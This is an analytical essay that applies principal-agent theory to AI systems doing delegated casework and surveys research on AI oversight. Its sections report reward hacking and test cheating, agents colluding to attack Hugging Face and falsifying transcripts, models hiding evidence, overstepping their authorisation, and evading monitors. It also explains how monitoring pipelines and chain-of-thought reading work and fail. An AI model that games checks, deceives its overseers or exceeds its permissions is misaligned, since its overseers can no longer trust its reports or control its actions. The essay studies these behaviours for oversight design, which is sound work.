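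Related distortions include taking bold action to look capable and sticking to a failing policy to avoid admitting a mistake. Proposed remedies include giving some decisions to less accountable people, changing how long officials serve, and making decisions less transparent. A principal can also add an overseer, although oversight sometimes makes the problem worse.

Accountability does have one advantage in the camera example, which is that the President discovers exactly which Secretaries are captured. Suppose she dismisses them after a trial year, and everyone then in office, including the replacements, serves a secure term. Decisions are right only 50% of the time in the trial year but 87.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 75% throughout if nobody were accountable. The trial therefore raises the overall share of right decisions if the secure term lasts longer than two years. Many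 civil services already do something similar when they put new officials on probation and then make them hard to dismiss.

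## Whether an AI system fits the theory

Probation works on officials who want to keep their jobs. Suppose the benefits office gives some of its files to an AI system, which reads the medical letters, looks up the rules and drafts a decision. The director is again delegating work that she will mostly not see in detail. As with a caseworker, the theory applies only if the AI has different interests from hers and information she lacks. The difference in information is easier to establish than the difference in interests.

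### What would count as a different interest

One can use Ross's model without settling whether a machine has feelings, because the model's utility function only summarises how a subordinate chooses between acts with different consequences. In this limited sense, an AI subordinate has an interest if its choices depend on consequences other than those the director cares about.

Suppose the system keeps drafting refusals that ignore the specialist's letter. A goal, a trained tendency or an error could produce the same drafts. The director might find out which it is by changing how the office grades the drafts.

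| Cause | What it would mean here | What happens when the grading program starts to penalise missing letters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system picks whatever it expects to earn a high grade | It mentions the letter, perhaps without using it |
| Trained tendency | Training strengthened a habit of writing short, confident refusals | The habit continues although it no longer earns anything |
| Error | The system cannot read some scanned pages | The same pages still go missing |

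A goal or a tendency is enough to create a delegation problem, because either one pulls the work away from what the principal wants. An error is closer to the incapacity described earlier. But rewards and penalties, the theory's best-known remedies, work only if the subordinate's choices respond to consequences that the principal controls. A system with a goal may respond in this way, but one with only a fixed tendency does not.

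The difference comes from when the incentives operate. Suppose that during training, a draft admitting that a page was illegible earned 0.5 points, while a draft with an invented summary earned 1 point, or nothing if the grader caught the invention. Training would then favour inventing summaries whenever the grader caught fewer than half of them. If the grader caught 20%, for example, an invented summary would earn 0.8 points on average.

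The director now checks 60% of files. A caseworker facing the same payoffs would stop inventing summaries, because he would expect to gain only 0.4 from it. An AI subordinate that stopped learning when its training ended may keep inventing them. The director's checks will find the invented summaries but will not discourage the system from producing more unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions.

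### What the director cannot see

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, describes missing information both before and after delegation. A buyer may not know beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised task, or afterwards whether it did the task well. The director similarly struggles to judge job applicants and closed files.

Unlike a caseworker, however, an AI agent can automatically record every document it opens, and developers can often read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Much of what the director does not know is therefore in a log that she has not read. But if deciding a claim takes her 20 minutes and reading the full log takes 30, she would save time by deciding the claim herself.

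The log may not contain the answer either. Kolt points out that researchers still do not know how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. So the premise of hidden information holds for now, although better records could weaken it.

### Whether cleverer agents cause larger losses

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that the losses would probably be modest even if both premises hold. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, some accumulate influence, and people gradually lose control.

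Hanson thought it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If delegation produces 100 and the principal loses 20 of it, she keeps 80. If more capable agents double both figures, she keeps 160. She would be worse off than before only if she lost more than 120 of the 200, and Hanson knew of nothing in the economic literature that predicted this.

The conditions that make delegation harder in that literature include more hidden information and action, noisier outcomes, impatience, risk aversion, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not one of them. The standard models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and they typically find limited losses. Hanson's example was a twelve-year-old monarch, who would not obviously do worse by choosing abler ministers. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically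 different has to show why.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the same literature and found that it relies on too many assumptions to settle the matter. They argued that Christiano's scenario does not require unusually large losses on each task, because AI systems could collect ordinary surpluses and later use them to gain influence. Agency models give the size of the surplus but leave out what the agent does with it afterwards.

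Carlier and Davidson raised a different objection for the case of a sudden accident, where the danger comes from an act that the principal never thought of. The vast majority of models exclude such accidents from the start because they assume that she knows every act available to the agent, so the modest losses in those models are no evidence against one. They also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They warned that the results depend heavily on details, and that most models assume somebody can enforce the contract.

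The inspection example shows how much an unforeseen act can matter. With a penalty of 100 and a gain of 15 from skimming, the director deters skimming by checking 15% of files. Suppose a cleverer subordinate can disguise nine in ten skimmed files so that a check finds nothing wrong. The condition becomes

$$0.1\,p\cdot 100\ge 15,$$

which requires her to check 150% of files. No amount of checking is enough, and nothing in her original calculation would have warned her.

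Hanson could fairly answer that disguise is a form of hidden action, which is already on the list. He claimed that intelligence does no harm when all else is equal. But a cleverer subordinate is likely to find more ways of hiding things, so all else may not stay equal. The disagreement then depends on whether the principal's ability to detect misconduct improves as fast as the subordinate's ability to conceal it.

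A defender of Hanson can also say that human principals are often caught unawares, and that economists would have modelled this more if it explained many real failures. The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted explained the scarcity of such models differently. They thought that once a model assumes an unforeseen harmful act, the harm follows so directly that the model teaches little. Neither argument establishes how often AI subordinates will find such acts. Researchers can learn that only by observing AI subordinates, and this dispute predates the systems that researchers have since observed.

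### The case for using the theory anyway

Kolt argues, more practically, that agency theory helps to locate problems even if it cannot predict their size. He treats the alignment problem, the challenge of building AI agents that pursue their goals reliably and safely, as a form of principal-agent problem. An AI agent told to run an online shop may make a profit, which is easy to measure, through dubious practices that nobody measures. The caseworker who skims files to earn a bonus for each one closed does much the same thing.

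The theory also raises useful questions about what happens when an AI agent hands parts of its task to other AI agents. Kolt asks whether the other agents should report only to the agent that appointed them or also to the human at the top, who may know even less about them. A minister faces the same question about caseworkers who report only to their supervisors.

Kolt is less hopeful about the usual remedies. Performance pay relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. A developer could try to build it in, but an agent that cared about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to remove. Fines, prison and disgrace would not obviously deter software. The principal can end the relationship by switching the agent off, but this may be expensive if the office has come to depend on it.

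He also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to fail from lack of competence rather than lack of motivation. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information in an unfamiliar situation. That is an error in the sense used above, and a bonus would not correct it.

### Models that supervise other models

Many AI systems now use one model to divide up a task and others to do the parts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the supervising model in such a system is a principal in the economists' sense.

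Their argument about information has two steps. First, each subordinate model receives instructions, documents and tool results that the supervisor does not automatically get. Second, the supervisor would have difficulty using all of this material, because a model has a limited context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) and tends to lose track of details in long texts. The supervisor therefore works from reports, as the director does.

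As evidence that an AI system's goals can differ from its principal's, Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in simulated settings, where some models deceived people or leaked information when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Researchers call such covert pursuit of misaligned goals "scheming". Rauba and colleagues class it under the older categories: a model that secretly works against its principal now is taking hidden action, while one that behaves well to win trust it will later abuse is a case of adverse selection, because it hides what type of subordinate it is.

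They answer several objections. One is that real agents do not maximise anything consistently. They reply that developers train models to optimise an objective, so the assumption may suit models better than it suits people. Another is that technology will eventually let supervisors see everything. They doubt this because a model's internal calculations are hard to interpret, and a supervisor who had to inspect every step would have little reason to delegate. A third is that nobody can design workable incentives for AI. They reply that a principal can also restrict which outcomes are possible.

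The argument is convincing about information but weaker about goals. A model optimised for an objective in training does not necessarily pursue it at work, as the invented summaries illustrate. Simulated threats of replacement are also weak evidence of how often goals diverge in ordinary office work. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with a model would be, and suggest that releasing the model to the public is the nearest equivalent.

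### An experiment on costly help

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, July 2026 preprint) tested how models behave when helping requires a sacrifice and mainly benefits somebody else. The test was a game based on Holmström's theory of teams, in which people hold back effort because they bear the whole burden of it and receive only part of the result.

In the main version, each of two AI agents had a case with several options, one of which was unsafe. Only the other agent could find out which. The game then went as follows:

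1. Each agent either answered an easy question of its own, earning 0.35 if it was right, or paid 0.10 to look up the unsafe option in the other's case.
2. An agent that had looked could post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent chose an option for its own case. A correct choice earned 0.15, and the team earned a further 0.50 if every choice was correct.

Helping therefore lowered an agent's score by 0.45 in total, including the 0.35 it gave up. If both agents helped and used the warnings, the score was $0.15+0.50-0.10=0.55$. If both worked only on their own questions, the score was normally 0.35, because the option that looked best was always the unsafe one.

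Malenfant tested fourteen models with publicly available weights and four leading commercial ones. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Paid to help | Earned its own reward | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 0% | 22% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 24% | 20% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma 4B | 2% | 67% | 0% |
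| Random choices | 56% | 14% | 12% |

Fable 5 and Gemma 4B look like shirkers, since they mostly took the private reward. Muse Spark 1.1 is harder to classify because it often failed to help but earned no private reward either. Fewer than half of its answers followed the required format, so some of its failures were probably due to inability. The smaller Gemma-2-2B paid to help 78% of the time but passed on useful information only 9% of the time. The figures for the commercial models come from three batches of fifteen games each, so small differences between them mean little.

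Raising the price of looking made the leading models help less often. GPT-5.6 Sol helped 99% of the time at a price of 0.15 and 4% of the time at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 helped 100% of the time when looking was free and 13% of the time at 0.40.

In a second test, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the tested agent's share of the team's reward. Success was worth 1 in total. An agent with share $\alpha$ gained $\alpha$ by helping and gave up 0.35 plus the price $k$, so helping paid if

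$$\alpha\ge 0.35+k.$$

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It always helped when its share was just above the threshold and never when it was just below. But Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 in 98%, although both could correctly identify which choice had the higher payoff. Their explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

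Fable 5 was the least helpful commercial model in the full game and the most self-sacrificing in the simplified one. A director who measured its public spirit in one setting would have badly misjudged it in the other. The theory needs a separate measure of motivation for human officials, but when the subordinate is a model, that measure may not carry over from one task to the next.

The payoffs in these games were also only numbers in the instructions. The results show that some models can act like the theory's self-interested subordinate when assigned that role, but not that a model has interests of its own.

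Another part of the study shows how optimisation can create a tendency nobody intended. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, which on its own would have looked like learned cooperation, but its paid help fell from 51% to almost nothing. The new instructions were to treat the best-looking option as unsafe and pick the next best. When Malenfant made an option's safety unrelated to how good it looked, success fell to 12.5%, and when the worst-looking option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

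### Cheating on tests

Some evidence from outside such games comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In June it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

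METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task disallowed. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
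| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A director whose staff falsify some of their records has a similar problem, because she must decide how to treat the suspect results before she can tell how good her staff are.

Kolt's point about competence does not explain this conduct, since the model was capable enough to find a way around the test. It is harder to say whether the conduct reflects a goal or a trained tendency. METR thinks the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so some cases may reflect unclear rules. But METR also mentions incidents, reported to it by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misconduct, and that is difficult to attribute to a misunderstanding.

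METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would be more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR also disclosed that OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of them.

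### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and outside researchers published findings in August, which Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside researchers' report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

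OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they began looking for ways to get a passing score regardless. About 700 eventually joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

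The 700 were the vast majority of the agents using the message board at the time. Many of the other 500 had probably stopped running or had not yet arrived, so we cannot conclude that the 500 refused.

This looks like collusion among subordinates, but without the favours that Tirole's foremen received. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. That does not explain why they helped, however, because an agent whose run ended could not use what the others learned. A model in which each agent maximises its own score therefore fits only part of what happened.

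The conduct does fit a strong tendency to get a passing score by any available means. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and tried to hide their cheating mainly from the scorer. He attributed most of the activity to an unreleased internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a released model bought by a department may not behave the same way.

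The investigation was limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the terms of the investigation excluded any judgment of the company's safeguards.

### Where the comparison breaks

An AI subordinate differs from a caseworker in at least five ways that affect the theory.

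1. **It has no wage or career.** Carlier and Davidson suggested that computing power could take the place of pay in the models, but an AI subordinate would have to value computing power for this to work, and a director might not want one that did.

2. **Training shapes its goals.** The office recruits people whose motives have already formed, and can only choose among them. A developer can try to produce the ally that political scientists tell principals to look for. But the developer grades what it can observe, so it may produce a system that merely looks like an ally during training.

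3. **Identical copies can fail together.** Suppose each caseworker has a 10% chance of misreading an unusual form. Two who read it independently will both be wrong 1% of the time. If an AI system has the same 10% chance but two copies always make the same mistake, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and the second reading is worthless. (Copies can still act differently if they receive different instructions or documents.) Easy copying also affects two of the conditions on Hanson's list in opposite directions. It makes each agent easier to replace, which should help the principal, but it may make coordination among agents easier.

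4. **Its actions can leave a complete record.** This could turn much of what economists call hidden action into action that the director has simply not looked at yet. The record has to be trustworthy, however. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, all on a small scale. A chain of thought can also give a misleading account of how the model reached its answer.

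5. **Several parties shape one system.** Kolt notes that the company behind an AI agent may expect it to serve the company's own commercial interests as well as the user's. Ministers, courts and legislatures also pull a caseworker in different directions, but they do it while he works, and he can tell his director about the conflict. The developer has done most of its shaping before the director writes her first instruction. If the system then drafts a bad refusal, she may be unable to tell whether the training or her own instructions caused it.

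## Applying the remedies to an AI subordinate

The director wants to prevent another bad refusal, whether the training or her own instructions caused the first one. Each remedy for caseworkers has some counterpart for an AI subordinate, but she does not control all of those counterparts.

| Remedy for a caseworker | Counterpart for an AI subordinate | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and probation | Training, and testing before use | The developer trains, and both can test |
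| Bonuses and penalties | Scores during training | The developer |
| Inspections and records | Logs, the chain of thought and automated reviewers | Both |
| Limits on discretion | Permissions for data, tools and actions | The office |

### Testing before use

*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies agency theory to organisations that adopt language models. It treats a model's unseen tendencies as hidden characteristics, like those of a job applicant, and borrows two remedies from the theory of hiring. In screening, the buyer examines the model, for example by running standard tests or trying to provoke bad behaviour. In signalling, the seller volunteers information, for example in a "model card" that describes the model.

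The framework sorts existing methods but doesn't measure how well they work. Signalling looks like the weaker of the two. Employers can put some trust in a degree because poor candidates find it hard to earn. A model card is easy to write, so it deserves little trust unless outsiders check it.

Screening an AI system is in some ways much easier than screening people. The director can give the system 1,000 old claims that tribunals have already settled and have its answers the same day. She can resubmit a file with only the claimant's age changed, which would not work on a caseworker who remembered the file. Nobody loses a job if she rejects the system.

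### Models that recognise a test

These advantages depend on the model behaving in a test as it would in real work. A model with evaluation awareness recognizes that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Rauba and colleagues connect this with scheming, because an agent that can tell a test from real use can behave well in the test and follow its own goal afterwards. In the benefits office, this is probably most like an inspection that the director announces in advance. Random checks keep caseworkers careful only if the caseworkers cannot tell when someone is watching, as in Calvo and Wellisz's model.

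Suppose one candidate model in ten would misbehave at work. If a test catches 80% of the bad models, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being bad. If most bad models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, that chance is about 8%, so the director has learned little beyond the original 10% estimate.

The problem seems to be growing. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises the warnings in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), which appeared in December. Each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so a test that seemed realistic to one may look fake to the next. The most capable models detect inconsistent replies from their tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Even a simulation built from real conversations can be detected if the simulated tools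 give contradictory results. The director's archive of old claims has the same weakness. For instance, the system could detect the test if it looks up a claimant's current address and the test database has no record of that person.

However, models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar real work. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

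The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of cases, depending on the model, but often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. They respected the warning 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one.

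Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real work, which used approximate matching and only six models.

The comparison with announced inspections therefore needs a correction. A caseworker who knows an inspector is coming but thinks the inspector is measuring speed may skim more files than usual. The director can't simply adjust for this. If a model respects warnings 50% of the time in a test, gaps like those Hsu and Arnesen found would put the real figure anywhere from 60% to 87%, and a different test might overstate the real figure instead.

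Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. In the Codex records, they wrote that they were being evaluated in 5% to 24% of cases, which counts only the suspicions they wrote down. An AI subordinate that believes a claimant is fictional might take less care when refusing the claim, although the study did not measure this.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing did lead to a rejection in September 2026, when OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in tests of whether it follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization", meaning it pushed ahead without asking permission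 and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

The model had improved in another respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. A director who worried only about shirking would have preferred it to the older model. The new model resembled Downs's zealot more than his conserver, at least in its readiness to go beyond its instructions.

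The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad test result, even at a commercial cost, but weaker evidence about how the model would have behaved in an office. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Comparing two models on the same test is fair only if both are equally likely to recognise it as a test, and newer models are more likely to do so. If Hsu and Arnesen's pattern held here, some of the decline might have come from the test. But assuming so would have been a much larger risk for OpenAI than cancelling the launch.

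### Scores in place of bonuses

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The director cannot offer the finished system a bonus, but the developer's scores serve a similar purpose during training.

Scoring a model avoids two costs of paying a caseworker, the surplus he keeps when he is careful and the extra pay he wants for bearing risk. A developer can avoid the surplus by making some scores negative, and the model does not need compensation for bad luck.

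The multitask problem still remains, because training also favours whatever the developer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for officials, a fixed salary, has no equivalent in reinforcement learning, since a model that gets the same score whatever it does learns nothing from the score. The developer has to also measure the neglected task or teach that task another way, such as showing the model examples of good work.

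Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend. Suppose the grader gives a draft decision one point for every medical letter it mentions. A system can earn all the points by copying the letters' titles from the index. A caseworker might think of the same trick, but he would have to decide to use it, and perhaps teach it to his colleagues. In training, a model tries a very large number of approaches, the ones that score well are strengthened, and every copy of the model gets the result.

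METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, indicate roughly how much this can distort a measurement, but they do not prove that training rewarded the same tricks.

OpenAI has also used AI agents to search for such failures in its models. Infobae lists some of their findings: models used other people's credentials to finish tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Fabricating records is the kind of false reporting that the veterans' hospitals practised. The list does not show how often models did these things, and a search aimed at failures will find more of them than a random sample would.

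GPT-6.1 Astra would also fit the multitask model. It got better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within its authority and reporting honestly, which are harder to score. But OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the decline, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

A developer that finds the flaw in a score can correct the score and train the model again, which a hospital cannot do with its schedulers. But the flaw is hard to find, because a successful hack looks like good work in the figures.

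### Paying the supplier

The director can still use financial incentives on the company that supplies the AI system, since the company does care about profit. Many suppliers bill by the token, a fragment of text used to measure computation. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) argues that this creates moral hazard. A supplier paid by the token gains from long-winded answers and from secretly substituting a cheaper model.

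Suppose the office pays a supplier 0.03 per token. The supplier's good model costs 0.02 per token to run and its weak model costs 0.005, so the supplier earns 0.01 per token with the good model and 0.025 with the weak one. The director sees only the finished draft and can't tell which model wrote it.

Sreenivas and Larson's alternative is to pay the supplier a share $\alpha$ of what the output is worth. Let $x$ be the number of tokens the supplier uses. In their model, accuracy is

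$$q=M\left(1-e^{-k(x-b)}\right)$$

once $x$ exceeds $b$, the number of tokens a model uses before it produces anything useful. $M$ is the highest accuracy it can reach, and $k$ is how fast it gets there. If a token costs the supplier $c$, it maximises $\alpha q-cx$ by choosing

$$x=b+\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{\alpha Mk}{c}\right).$$

A supplier with a larger share uses more tokens, but each extra token adds less accuracy than the last. The supplier also typically chooses to run the cheap model until its share reaches a threshold, then switches to the better one all at once, because below that threshold the extra accuracy doesn't repay the extra cost.

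Sreenivas and Larson estimated $M$, $k$ and $b$ by running small, publicly available models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. They calculated a threshold of about 37% for two Llama models on the mathematics questions. The next table applies their formulas and estimates to that pair, with a perfect set of answers worth 100.

| Supplier's share | Model it uses | Accuracy | What the buyer keeps |
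|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Weak | 43% | 37 |
| 36% | Weak | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | Better | 71% | 44 |
| 60% | Better | 75% | 30 |

Raising the supplier's share from 14% to 36% costs the buyer far more and improves the work only slightly. Raising it to 37% improves the work a lot, and going much higher mostly pays the supplier more for little further improvement. With people, a slightly larger bonus often buys slightly more effort, so a director can find the right level gradually. Here, she could raise the share several times, see little change and give up just before the large improvement.

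They also simulated a supplier and a buyer as simple learning programs that started without knowing the formulas. The supplier program's thresholds were usually within 10–15% of the calculated ones. For the Llama pair, it switched at 41%. The buyer program also settled close to the best share. In another pairing, the more capable model used so many tokens before answering that it would not have been worth using even at a share of 100%.

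These results show that the mathematics works with realistic accuracy curves, but they are weaker evidence about real suppliers. For most pairings, Sreenivas and Larson chose the better model's cost so that a switch would occur. They also assumed that the buyer can check every answer for free. Mathematics questions have known answers, but the director may learn that a refusal was wrong only after an appeal. The supplier would have a reason to grant doubtful claims if she paid it for decisions that nobody appealed.

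### Reading the model's reasoning

A director who rewards results still wants to know how her subordinate reached them. She can read a caseworker's notes and ask him questions. She may also be able to read an AI system's chain of thought, which can show whether it misunderstood her instructions or deliberately disregarded them. Hsu and Arnesen could explain the poor test results only because the models had written down what they thought the test was for.

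Rauba and colleagues give reasons not to rely too heavily on what a model writes about its reasoning. A model usually writes its explanation of a decision afterwards, and the supervisor may never see the original reasoning. Researchers have also proposed models that do more of their reasoning in internal calculations instead of words, which would leave supervisors less to read.

The developer can also spoil the evidence by misusing it. Suppose honest work on a difficult training task earns 0.6 points on average, and a trick that fools the grader earns 1. The table compares a grader that sees only the result with one that also reads the reasoning and gives no points to a model that writes down a plan to cheat.

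| Conduct during training | Score if the grader sees only the result | Score if the grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and does not mention it | 1 | 1 |

With the second grader, training still favours cheating over honest work, but it also favours hiding the plan to cheat. With the first, training doesn't reward the model for hiding its plan, so a person who reads the reasoning has a better chance of finding the trick and fixing the score. This is the argument for keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. Similarly, if a supervisor disciplines caseworkers for recording doubts in their files, they soon stop recording them, but their decisions don't improve.

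OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats as a separate subject how to monitor agents without encouraging them to obfuscate or evade. Separating graders from monitors probably doesn't remove the problem entirely. If a developer keeps changing its training until the monitors stop flagging problems, it may end up with a model that behaves well or one that the monitors cannot read. METR had this in mind when it said that a much better-behaved successor to GPT-5.6 Sol would worry it more.

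### Automated reviewers

Nobody could read everything that thousands of AI agents write, so developers use other AI systems to do most of the reading. Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes the arrangement that OpenAI published in October 2026, which uses little computation at first and more on suspicious cases:

1. Small programs called activation probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal calculations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
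2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to work out what happened.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The fourth stage is the kind of duplicate channel Downs recommended. To avoid detection, an agent that falsifies its own transcript would also have to falsify the network records.

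OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Suppose agents take 100 unauthorised actions in a week and the probes flag 80. On average, the random sample includes only one of the other 20, so it hardly improves detection. It is more useful for estimating how many the probes miss. If the sample turns up ten cases in a month, the probes probably missed about 200. The director's random samples of claims served the same purpose.

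NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its own use of Codex, and sends them straight to the reviewing model. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more, which is far more often than a human supervisor could.

The monitoring system has performed well in the cases OpenAI has described, but most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The system was not running on the security tests in which the Hugging Face attack began. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the real agents broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody had published an independent validation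 of this result. OpenAI had also expanded the system after studying the incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

An incident on 20 September is better evidence because it was live. An agent in training reached the internet through a gap in the rules for looking up addresses. Monitors flagged it after 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. Most of the delay came after detection. Alerts, like the nurses' time stamps in Udaipur, control behaviour only when somebody acts on them.

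### Whether reviewers would cover for other models

An automated reviewer is a supervisor in Tirole's sense, but the unwritten deals that his foremen made depend on repeated contact. A developer can prevent such contact, as no employer of foremen can, by reviewing each case with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier cases and no career to protect.

But models can fail to report each other even without colluding. Suppose a reviewing model normally catches 80% of another model's unauthorised actions. If both models have learned to treat half of those actions as harmless, the reviewer will pass that half and catch 80% of the rest, which is 40% of the total. A reviewer from a different developer might help, provided its training did not produce the same tendency.

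The Hugging Face attack and the reports about GPT-5.6 Sol show that a model may join in misconduct or ask another model to conceal it, but they do not show how often a model assigned as a reviewer would agree. Malenfant's games do not settle this either, because warning a colleague about a danger is different from reporting that colleague to a superior.

A developer can test its reviewers by giving them cases where it already knows the answer. OpenAI lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current activity among its methods. The director could test a human supervisor the same way by slipping a few badly decided files into the pile. However, a reviewing model may recognise the planted cases, so evaluation awareness affects the supervisor as well as the subordinate.

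Outside assessors are a further check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four organisations access to some of its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

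The developer still hosts these assessors, which creates the risk of friendly relations that Tirole described. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and rules for publication. These should make favours harder to exchange, but the published assessments will show how well they work. Until then, outsiders depend largely on what the company chooses to release, such as the six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour that accompanied OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September.

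### Permissions and the cost of asking

The director can also limit what the system can do. Instead of telling it not to open another team's files, as she would tell a caseworker, she can deny it access to them. She can let it read medical records but not change them, or draft a refusal but not send it. These limits do not depend on the system's motives, so they are useful when she trusts neither the tests nor the developer's scores.

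Such limits can still have gaps, as the September incident demonstrated. They also make the system less useful. Let $h$ be the chance that a step does harm, $H$ the cost of that harm and $s$ the cost of stopping to ask. If the director's answer is always right, the system should ask whenever

$$hH>s.$$

With $s=2$, a system about to open an unfamiliar folder, where a mistake would cause a loss of 20, should ask first when the chance of harm is above 10%. Before sending a final refusal, where a mistake would cause a loss of 1,000, it should ask when the chance is above 0.2%. A single threshold for every action will therefore be too strict for the folder or too loose for the refusal.

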